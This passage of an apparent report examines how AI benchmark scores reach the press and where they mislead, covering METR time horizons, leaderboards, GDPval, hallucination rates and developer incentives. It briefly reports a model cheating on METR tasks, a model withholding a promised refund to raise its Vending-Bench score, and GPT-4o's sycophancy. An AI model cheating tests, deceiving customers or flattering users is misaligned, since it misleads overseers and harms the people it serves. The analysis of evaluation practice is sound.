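Some of the outside results would have changed the news coverage. OpenAI said that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, and both Riley and Rojas reported that the two were close. On its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Both findings can be correct, since the first compares Sol with Astra and the second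 compares it with its predecessor, which is the comparison a programmer needs when deciding whether to upgrade.

Artificial Analysis also reached readers through OpenAI's launch post. Mowshowitz counted its Intelligence Index among the nine benchmarks graphed there, although the index ranked Astra behind Fable 5.2. The graphs showed cost as well as score, and in most of them OpenAI's models matched Anthropic's at a much lower price. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had selected the graphs partly to show this. Fable led the index only when run at maximum effort. At the next setting down, the leading models tied at 62.

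### Why the first day matters

A reporter writing on launch day can include an outside score only if one exists by then. Marcus published a newsletter on the day GPT-6 Astra launched and was able to include ARC Prize's post, which gave scores of 63% for the standard setup and 99% for the adapted one. The post had 293,000 views in the version Marcus showed, so many people had the chance to see the lower score.

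The higher number spread anyway. OpenAI had not described the setup beside it, and news stories compared it with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard setup. Three days later, Constantin (2026) corrected the comparison in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, and admitted that the site had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. Astra's improvement over Sol in the standard setup was about 55 points, which was still a huge gain, but the mistaken comparison put it at 92.

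EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported both results clearly on 28 October, almost eight weeks after the launch. Artificial Analysis had released a new version of its index the day before, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place, so anyone choosing a model that week had less reason to care how GPT-6 Astra got its September score.

The Intelligence Index had a similar reception in September. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and the news site Engadget repeated the claim in the headline of Campbell's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026). The same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on the index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did improve on Artificial Analysis' coding index, scoring 2 points more than its predecessor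 while using about a third as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

Launch-day scores from outsiders can also go out of date quickly. A reporter who had used the outside score would have had a better story, but Artificial Analysis revised its index the next day and later put GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 level.

There is even less time for corrections when several companies release models within days of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes one such period in July. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, came out on 8 July and scored 54 on the index. Within two days, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, whose best model scored 59, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 51. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and scored 57.

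An evaluator who took a week to check Grok 4.5 would have published on 15 July, after the OpenAI and Meta launches and a day before Kimi K3. By 17 July, four of the ten highest-scoring models on the index were less than ten days old. An accurate finding that Grok's launch figures were a few points too high would have been useful to Grok's customers, but few editors would have given it much space.

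November was nearly as crowded. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis published its results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Rojas's story about OpenAI's launch appeared on 19 November.

This pace rewards evaluators who can publish at launch, which makes them more dependent on developers for early access. It also favors tests that a computer can run and grade overnight. A month-long study of real users will miss the launch window, however good it is.

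### The horse-race objection

Political journalists use the term "horse race" for election coverage that focuses on who is ahead and neglects what the candidates would do. Scorecards can encourage the same kind of coverage of AI. In its article about July, Artificial Analysis announced that Kimi K3 had entered the index at number three and that only number one had not changed. This made the order of the top models sound more definite than the evidence allowed, because Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only one point, 60 to 59, which is well within the uncertainty of the index.

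A rank also leaves out much of what a buyer wants to know. According to the same article, Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04. For many customers, that difference matters more than the one-point gap in score. Artificial Analysis deserves credit for publishing both scores and costs, but headlines that report the rank seldom include the cost.

Defenders of scorecards reply that without outside evaluators, only the developers' own numbers would circulate. Developers already rank themselves against rivals in their launch posts, and they would keep doing so. People outside OpenAI would not have had the 62.7% to compare with the 99.9%, or the coding score showing that Sol had slipped.

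Most of the news stories in November used the developer's number even though an outside one was available, which weakens this reply somewhat. The independent scores mainly helped readers who went looking for them, such as subscribers to specialist newsletters. The scores may also restrain developers, who know that an outsider will probably test any claim they make, but that effect is hard to observe.

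Better reporting would answer much of the objection. Evaluation Cards, a public database of evaluation results, has a guide for journalists that calls launch posts "often engineered for headlines" and sets out a three-minute check. A reporter looks up the model and checks whether the company or an outsider measured the score, how much of the setup is documented, and whether compared scores used the same method. Instead of "Model X is the best", the guide suggests writing that the model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark and that the database has no independent results for it.

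That check would have caught the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% if the database already held both results and their setups. On launch day, the database may have no outside results for the new model, but the reporter can still say so in one sentence of the story.

Chan read several companies' announcements and found in 2024 that specific claims about a named benchmark were almost always correct, while headline claims were often misleading. Attributing the claims to the company doesn't solve this. Engadget correctly wrote "OpenAI says", and Ars Technica correctly wrote that Claude 3 was "claimed" to have near-human abilities, but both outlets still made the company's boldest claim the headline.

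### How readers respond to scores

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings on which many scorecards appear. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five were doctoral students, two were postdocs and one was a master's student. Sadeghi recruited them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts, talked with each for 30 to 45 minutes, and sorted their remarks into themes.

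The paper's main finding is that the participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Seven of the eight thought companies could game fixed benchmarks, and one brought up Meta's Llama 4, whose entry on Arena differed from the model Meta released. They used rankings as a rough guide for shortening a list of candidates, then tried the models themselves.

The paper says that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but continued to use them. However, five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their choices. Sadeghi showed every participant examples of leaderboards during the interview, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression. Continued use is also a poor description of participants who had never looked at a ranking.

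Colleagues mattered more than rankings. Seven of the eight participants said they chose models mainly on recommendations from peers, and one said these recommendations accounted for 90% of use. One participant trusted peers most, outside companies next and the developer last, which suggests that independence makes a score more credible. Scorecards could still influence the choice indirectly, because the colleague who recommends a model may have seen one. Several participants waited for other people to adopt a new model first, which would make launch-day scores matter less to them than to the press.

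Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show cost. The Intelligence Index already does so, and EconoTimes evidently thought prices were the most newsworthy part of the November launch. One participant outside language research could not tell what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. Both remarks can help people who design scorecards, but eight academics at or near one university can't represent companies that buy AI, let alone investors. Sadeghi and colleagues also say that the sample doesn't support general conclusions.

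The evidence on commercial adoption is a correlation with leaderboard rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions it in passing, citing a 2024 paper by Chang and colleagues, and gives no figure. Rank and adoption would likely correlate even if no buyer had ever seen a leaderboard, since better models should both rank higher and sell more. Large companies also have more money for research and more salespeople, which would produce the same pattern.

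Share prices are similarly hard to interpret, because investors learn a model's price, features and availability on launch day along with its scores, and a rise in the company's shares could reflect any of them. Prediction markets that pay out on which company tops a particular leaderboard are even harder to interpret, because traders have to predict the scores whether or not they believe the scores reflect ability.

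None of this evidence isolates the effect of an independent score. An experiment could do so. Researchers would recruit people who choose AI models for their employers and assign them at random to five versions of the same launch story:

- The first version has no score.
- The second has a score credited to the developer.
- The third has the same score credited to an independent evaluator.
- The fourth has the developer's score and a lower independent one together.
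- The fifth has the developer's score alone, and the lower independent score follows a week later.

Everyone would then say how capable they thought the model was and spend a small budget choosing from several models, immediately and again after two weeks. The second and third groups differ only in who is credited, so comparing them would measure the value of independence. Comparing the fourth and fifth groups after two weeks would show whether a late correction has as much effect as an early one.

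The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of one group choose the model and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% in another. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384 people, or about 1,900 in all. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

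Researchers could test more cheaply whether rank itself attracts buyers by comparing real purchases of models with nearly tied scores. If two models differ by a single point, their abilities are probably similar, so a large sales gap between first and second place would suggest that rank affects sales. July's top two would have been a poor test case because their prices were so different. Researchers would need many pairs of similarly priced models, along with sales or usage data that developers mostly keep private.

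An evaluator could also run a trial by randomly choosing whether to publish each result at launch or three days later. Researchers could then count the news stories that included the score and track the model's use on services that offer many companies' models. This would measure how timing affects real coverage, but gathering enough launches would take a long time, and the evaluator would have to withhold some results when its readers most want them.

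## Why some measures draw more attention than others

Publishing early helps a score spread, but late scores can also draw attention. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model for its time-horizon graph, and it skips some models altogether, so its results usually miss the launch window, but the press still covers them. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the tech world seems preoccupied with the graph's next update on some days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the graph with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from US Senator Bernie Sanders. The graph reaches a wide audience partly because it gives results in hours, a familiar unit.

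### What makes a score easy to repeat

Most benchmark scores mean little to outsiders. Even one of the computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed could not interpret a percentage on MMLU. A score draws more attention when someone converts it into hours, money or an exam grade, or compares it with what a professional can do. Rankings are also easy to repeat, which helps composite indexes, and a picture can draw attention without any number.

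Converting a test score into a percentile requires choosing a comparison group, which headlines rarely mention. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this figure relied on a comparison group that included many people retaking the exam after failing it. For the same exam score, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among people who passed.

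### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, a horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR starts by timing people on the tasks in its test. Version 1.1, introduced in January, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It combines the successful times using the geometric mean, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks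 and relied on an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the model on the tasks, six times each. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a better model. The value of β determines how much the odds fall each time t doubles. METR fits α and β to the model's successes and failures. At a 50% chance the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so α = β log₂(t). The 50% horizon is therefore t = 2^(α/β).

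Suppose α and β are both 0.693 for some model, with time measured in hours. The horizon is then 2¹, or two hours. Since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Time a person needs | Model's odds of success | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
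| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model would appear on the graph at two hours, although it fails one in five half-hour tasks and completes one in five eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon based on the same curve. In this example it is 30 minutes.

### The latest figures

On 20 November, METR updated the graph with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

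Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, gives figures with 95% confidence intervals from METR's data file as it stood in October, before the update.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
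| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranking depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but a shorter one at 80%. The confidence intervals are so wide that neither difference means much. The 80% column is more useful to someone deciding how much work to hand over without checking, but it gets far less publicity.

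### What the hours do not mean

Metavert reproduces the numbers carefully, but its page opens with the most common misreading, that METR measures how long a model can work before a person has to step in. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects this. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 are how long the tasks take a person, which indicates their difficulty. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so Opus 4.6 might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. The figure doesn't show how well the model would do if left running for 12 hours.

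Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* makes a different mistake, describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer with a two-hour job can't tell from the horizon which group the job belongs to.

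Hours also sound as if they apply to any kind of work. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the time-horizon measure's limitations, written by one of the measure's main authors. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even for software, METR recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the code would probably need less time.

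Coast FM told its audience that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That is how long the time horizon takes to double, and a model with twice the horizon doesn't automate twice as much work. METR points out that even if such a model needed human help half as often, each failure would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### How precise the horizons are

Version 1.1 had few tasks long enough to test the best models. According to Metavert, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR put the early Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours". Most of the human times for long tasks are also estimates. In January, METR (2026) said it had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

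Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. In March, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to under eight. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours for that model, then found a mistake in its calculation.

Cheating can matter even more. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the most useful to a customer, who wouldn't accept a faked result, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model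 might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly.

The growth trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double. However, if METR's guesses of the human times are worse for long tasks than for short ones, the recent growth rate could be off as well.

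The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian object to treating every doubling of the horizon as an equal gain in ability, though they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly changed among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the graph.

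### Why the graph spread anyway

METR's time horizon appeals to readers because it makes benchmark performance intuitive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls it the most useful way to do this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Readers outside METR have drawn much larger conclusions. Optimists cite the time-horizon graph as evidence that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching disaster (The Star, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026), although the graph measures neither.

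Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR could have chosen a very different headline from the same data. METR's 2025 paper divided its tasks by "messiness", or how much they shared the complications of real work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Transformer considers this result more realistic and argues that it would have had much less impact.

METR's time horizon probably drew more attention than the success rate below 30% on "messy" tasks. People need to know what "messy" means before they can repeat that figure, and it doesn't produce a dramatic line on a graph. But METR had a good reason to prefer the horizon, because it can compare models from 2019 and 2025 on one scale. Few single benchmarks could do this, since early models would score near zero and later ones near 100%.

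The models behind the 30% figure are now far out of date, but newer evidence also suggests that the horizon overstates how much real work AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of 80% horizons on METR's scale with internal figures from two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, but they were extrapolated from Epoch's composite index, which may explain some of the gap.

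METR's November update also tried to measure judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. Newsroom America and Faisal both mentioned the weakness in judgment in their headlines, so an awkward result can get attention, even though it is harder to graph than a time horizon of a work week.

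### Profits from a simulated business

Vending-Bench, from the startup Andon Labs, scores models in dollars. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each model started with $500, and its score was its net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844.

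In the worst of its five runs, Sonnet finished with $476, less than it started with, a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. Someone thinking of putting a model in charge of a real business would want to know how often that happens, and five runs are too few to tell. The human result is an even weaker benchmark because it comes from one person.

The dollar amounts depend on how many customers the simulation's designers include and how they make those customers respond to prices, so more generous settings would raise every model's profit. The amounts are useful for comparing models tested on the same version, but they don't predict what a model would earn in a real shop.

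A final balance also doesn't show how the model made the money. In February 2026, Andon Labs described a run of a later version of the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and did not pay it. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and withholding the refund raised its score.

### Comparisons with experts

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. An expert and a model each do the same task, such as writing a legal brief or making a spreadsheet. Other experts in the field then choose the better result without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and said the model performed at or above the level of human experts.

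GDPval gives the model a defined task and the files it needs, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants and which documents matter. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% therefore doesn't mean it could do that share of an expert's job. The score also counts every loss equally, whether the model's report had slightly clumsy charts or an error that could cost the client a fortune.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that no longer involves human experts. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GDPval-AA uses 220 of OpenAI's published tasks, and AI judges compare one model's work with another's to produce an Elo rating. Claude Fable 5.1's rating of 1,853 in September therefore showed how it compared with other models, not whether it was better than a professional. Its 29-point lead over Claude Opus 5 would mean winning about 54% of their comparisons under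 the standard Elo formula. Someone who remembers GDPval as the test against human experts could easily misread the rating or the lead.

### The pelican on a bicycle

In Willison's test, a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image defined by code. The test has no score to explain, and anyone can see whether the bicycle has a proper frame and the bird is sitting on it.

Willison began asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle partly as a joke, and few customers need such drawings. The result is some evidence of a model's ability, because the model has to work out in code where each shape should go. But readers usually see only one or a few attempts, and another might look much better or worse. They also judge by eye, with no agreed rule for weighing a good beak against a broken wheel.

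Developers know about the test. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, shared a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle. The blog kuber.studio calls such tests "demo-benchmarks" and argues that because the request never changes, labs can easily prepare for it before the next release and would be foolish not to. This account of the incentive is plausible, but the post gives no evidence that any lab has trained a model on pelicans.

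Willison proposed a check in November 2025. If a model draws an excellent pelican on a bicycle but does badly with other animals on other vehicles, its developer has probably prepared for the pelican. Dean's video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a small car, but this is weak evidence against such narrow preparation because Google chose what to show. A developer could also target the benchmark without gaming it by training on many animals and vehicles, which would make the model better at drawing in code.

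### The "hallucination rate"

The label on a score can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. On AA-Omniscience, the factual knowledge test in the Intelligence Index, models must answer questions on 42 topics without looking anything up. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

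GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Many readers would misread this as the share of all its answers that were false.

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate alone can't show how often a model is wrong. If Astra answered half the questions correctly, then out of every 100 questions it would get 50 right and 50 × 0.59 = 29.5 wrong, half as many wrong answers as the label suggests. The other 20.5 would be partial answers or questions it declined.

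The table compares this case with two imaginary models.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, if half its answers are correct | 50% | 59% | 29.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Model C | 20% | 40% | 32% |

Model B has the highest hallucination rate and the fewest wrong answers. Model C has the lowest rate and the most.

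The rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose Astra learned the answers to 10 of the 20.5 questions it had not attempted or had only partly answered, and nothing else changed. It would have 60 right and 29.5 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise to 29.5 / 40, or 74%.

Artificial Analysis calculates the rate this way because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge from one that guesses, and the first is safer to rely on. The rate distinguishes them well, but a name such as "guess rate on missed questions" would have prevented most of the confusion, though it would have drawn less attention in headlines.

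Even the 29.5% would not apply to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test, and the remaining ones are harder than what most people ask. OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, as corrected the same day, gave a hallucination rate of 2%. A reader who saw both figures might think the newer model made things up thirty times as often, but the figures come from different tests.

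### Being understood and being valid

Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant. The correct answer is that it rains on three in ten days with similar conditions, but New York was the only city where most people chose it. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. People knew what a percentage was, but the forecast did not specify what it was a percentage of.

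The hallucination rate leaves out the same information. A time horizon leaves out even more, because a reader needs to know whose hours they are, what kind of work they refer to and how often the model succeeds. The rain study suggests that many people fill such gaps with a guess. A natural guess is that a 12-hour time horizon means the model can work alone for 12 hours.

Going back to raw scores would not solve this. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no valid scale, meaning one on which each extra point is always the same amount of improvement. If so, a percentage on a coding test has the same defect as a time horizon, and fewer people misread the percentage only because it gets less attention.

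Evaluators could keep reporting results in hours but also state the type of task, the success rate, the human comparison and the uncertainty. For example, they could write that on software tasks with a clear right answer, Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time when the work would take a skilled newcomer 12 hours, and that the true length could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. This wouldn't fit in a headline, but it would fit in the first paragraph of a news story.

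Evaluators may worry that such a wide range would make people distrust the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Most of the paper's examples, such as unemployment figures, had much narrower ranges than METR's, so an interval of 5 to 61 hours could reduce trust further, though that loss of trust would be justified.

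## Why developers test against likely benchmarks and which results they publish

Developers can usually guess which scores will get attention, because the same few benchmarks and indexes appear at launch after launch. A company may run a coding benchmark before a release to find faults in the code its model writes, to learn what scores the press is about to see, or both. The test is the same in each case, so it doesn't reveal the company's motive.

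### Reasons for testing before a launch

After an update went wrong, OpenAI described its pre-launch testing in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which lists four kinds of check. OpenAI runs sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, which it treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Experienced staff talk to the model at length, which they call "vibe checks". OpenAI also tests for safety problems. Finally, it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how much they use it. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimated that this testing produces hundreds of measurements per release, from public benchmarks such as GPQA and similar private tests.

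The reason for testing that most clearly serves users is to catch regressions, which are tasks the old model could do and the new one can't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends keeping a set of tasks the system already handles and expecting it to pass nearly all of them, so that any drop is a warning. Without such a set, a team learns about faults from complaints and can't tell a real decline from chance.

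Tests also help a developer choose between candidate models. OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, far too many for staff to judge in conversation. Anthropic recommends that teams improve a system by testing it on tasks it mostly fails at first, which gives them "a hill to climb". It also warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization. For example, a team that only checks whether an agent searches the web when it should won't notice if the agent also searches when it shouldn't.

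Developers also test for two reasons mainly related to the launch. They want to know what outsiders will report, so that a low score doesn't surprise them, and they need comparisons with rivals for the announcement. Developers rarely state these reasons, but some of their behavior is consistent with them. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC Prize's harness in July, OpenAI reran the games with its own settings and published the better result. Developers can also pay for an outside evaluation before release. The founders of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that they run private benchmarks for AI companies that want to understand what they have built.

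A private test is enough for finding regressions, and often better, since secret tasks can't leak into the training data. An announcement needs a test that readers recognize and that rivals have also taken. If a developer has a good private test and still tunes its model against a famous public one, publicity is probably part of the reason. (Public benchmarks are also free, which matters more to a small company than to OpenAI.)

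Even tests meant purely for users can mislead a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. The scores it did have looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and started to withdraw it three days later. Outside benchmarks played no obvious part in this. The company trusted its own test results over the testers' doubts, which it couldn't measure, and press attention would have pushed it further in the same direction.

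### The economics of measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to teach only the basic skills the test covered and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking.

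Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right. When duties compete for a worker's time, rewarding one pulls effort away from the others. An employer should therefore reward the measured duty less when the rest of the job is harder to measure, and a fixed wage can be the best contract. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. She was gaming the test, which is different from targeting it by spending the year on basic skills.

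The same reasoning applies to a developer with a fixed amount of staff time and computing power. Let a be the share it spends on an ability that a benchmark measures, and b the share it spends on one that no benchmark measures, so a + b = 1. Suppose users get a value of √a + √b from the finished model, so each extra bit of effort on an ability helps less than the one before. A developer that cared only about its users would split its effort equally between the two.

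Now suppose that a good score also brings attention, worth w√a to the developer. The developer then chooses the split that maximizes

(1 + w)√a + √b

At the best split, shifting a little effort either way gains nothing, so (1 + w) / (2√a) = 1 / (2√b), which gives a/b = (1 + w)².

If w = 1, the developer spends four times as much on the measured ability as on the other, so a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The measured score rises 26%, from √0.5 = 0.707 to √0.8 = 0.894. The unmeasured ability falls 37%. Users' total value falls 5%, from 1.414 to 1.342.

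| Strength of attention (w) | Effort on the measured ability | Change in the score | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | +4.6% | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | +18% | −2% |
| 1 | 80% | +26% | −5% |
| 2 | 90% | +34% | −11% |

The model in this example really is better at what the benchmark measures, without any cheating, and someone who sees only the score will believe it has improved by a quarter. The second row suggests that a little targeting does almost no harm. The exact percentages depend on the assumed square roots, so they aren't estimates for any real company.

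### When targeting helps users

The 5% loss also assumes that the developer would have divided its effort correctly if nobody had been watching. If users instead care twice as much about the measured ability, their value is 2√a + √b, but a developer that misjudges them might still split its effort equally. Attention with w = 1 would then move the developer to a = 0.8, the best split for these users, and raise their value by about 5%, from 2.121 to 2.236.

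A broader benchmark can also help. If the score counts both abilities equally, attention to the score gives the developer no reason to move away from an equal split. Training one ability can also improve another. If each unit of effort on the measured ability improved the other ability as much as half a unit spent on it directly, users in this example would be best off if all the effort went to the measured ability.

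Effort may not be fixed, either. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study cases in which a worker's costs depend only on total effort, so rewarding one duty takes time from another. But a company that raises money on the strength of its scores could hire more people to work on the measured ability without moving anyone off other work, and users would gain. The assumption of fixed effort is probably closer to the truth in the last weeks before a launch, when time is short.

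Evaluators can change developers' incentives by changing how they score answers. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that almost every benchmark had used the percentage of correct answers, so a model lost nothing by guessing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earned 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earned zero. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to subtract a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. Hill-Smith said of the earlier models' overconfidence that "you can partially blame us". A developer that targets the newer score has a reason to make its model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

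Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, have worked out how much weight a test should get once developers respond to it. In the simplest case, with one test and one kind of effort, their answer is

best weight = u × x / (x + rs)

Here u is the value of the ability to society, x is how much the score responds to a given amount of spending, s is how much the score varies by chance, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. With u = 1, x = 4 and rs = 1, the best weight is 0.8. If the score responds a quarter as much (x = 1), the best weight drops to 0.5, because rewarding the score then achieves less for the same risk.

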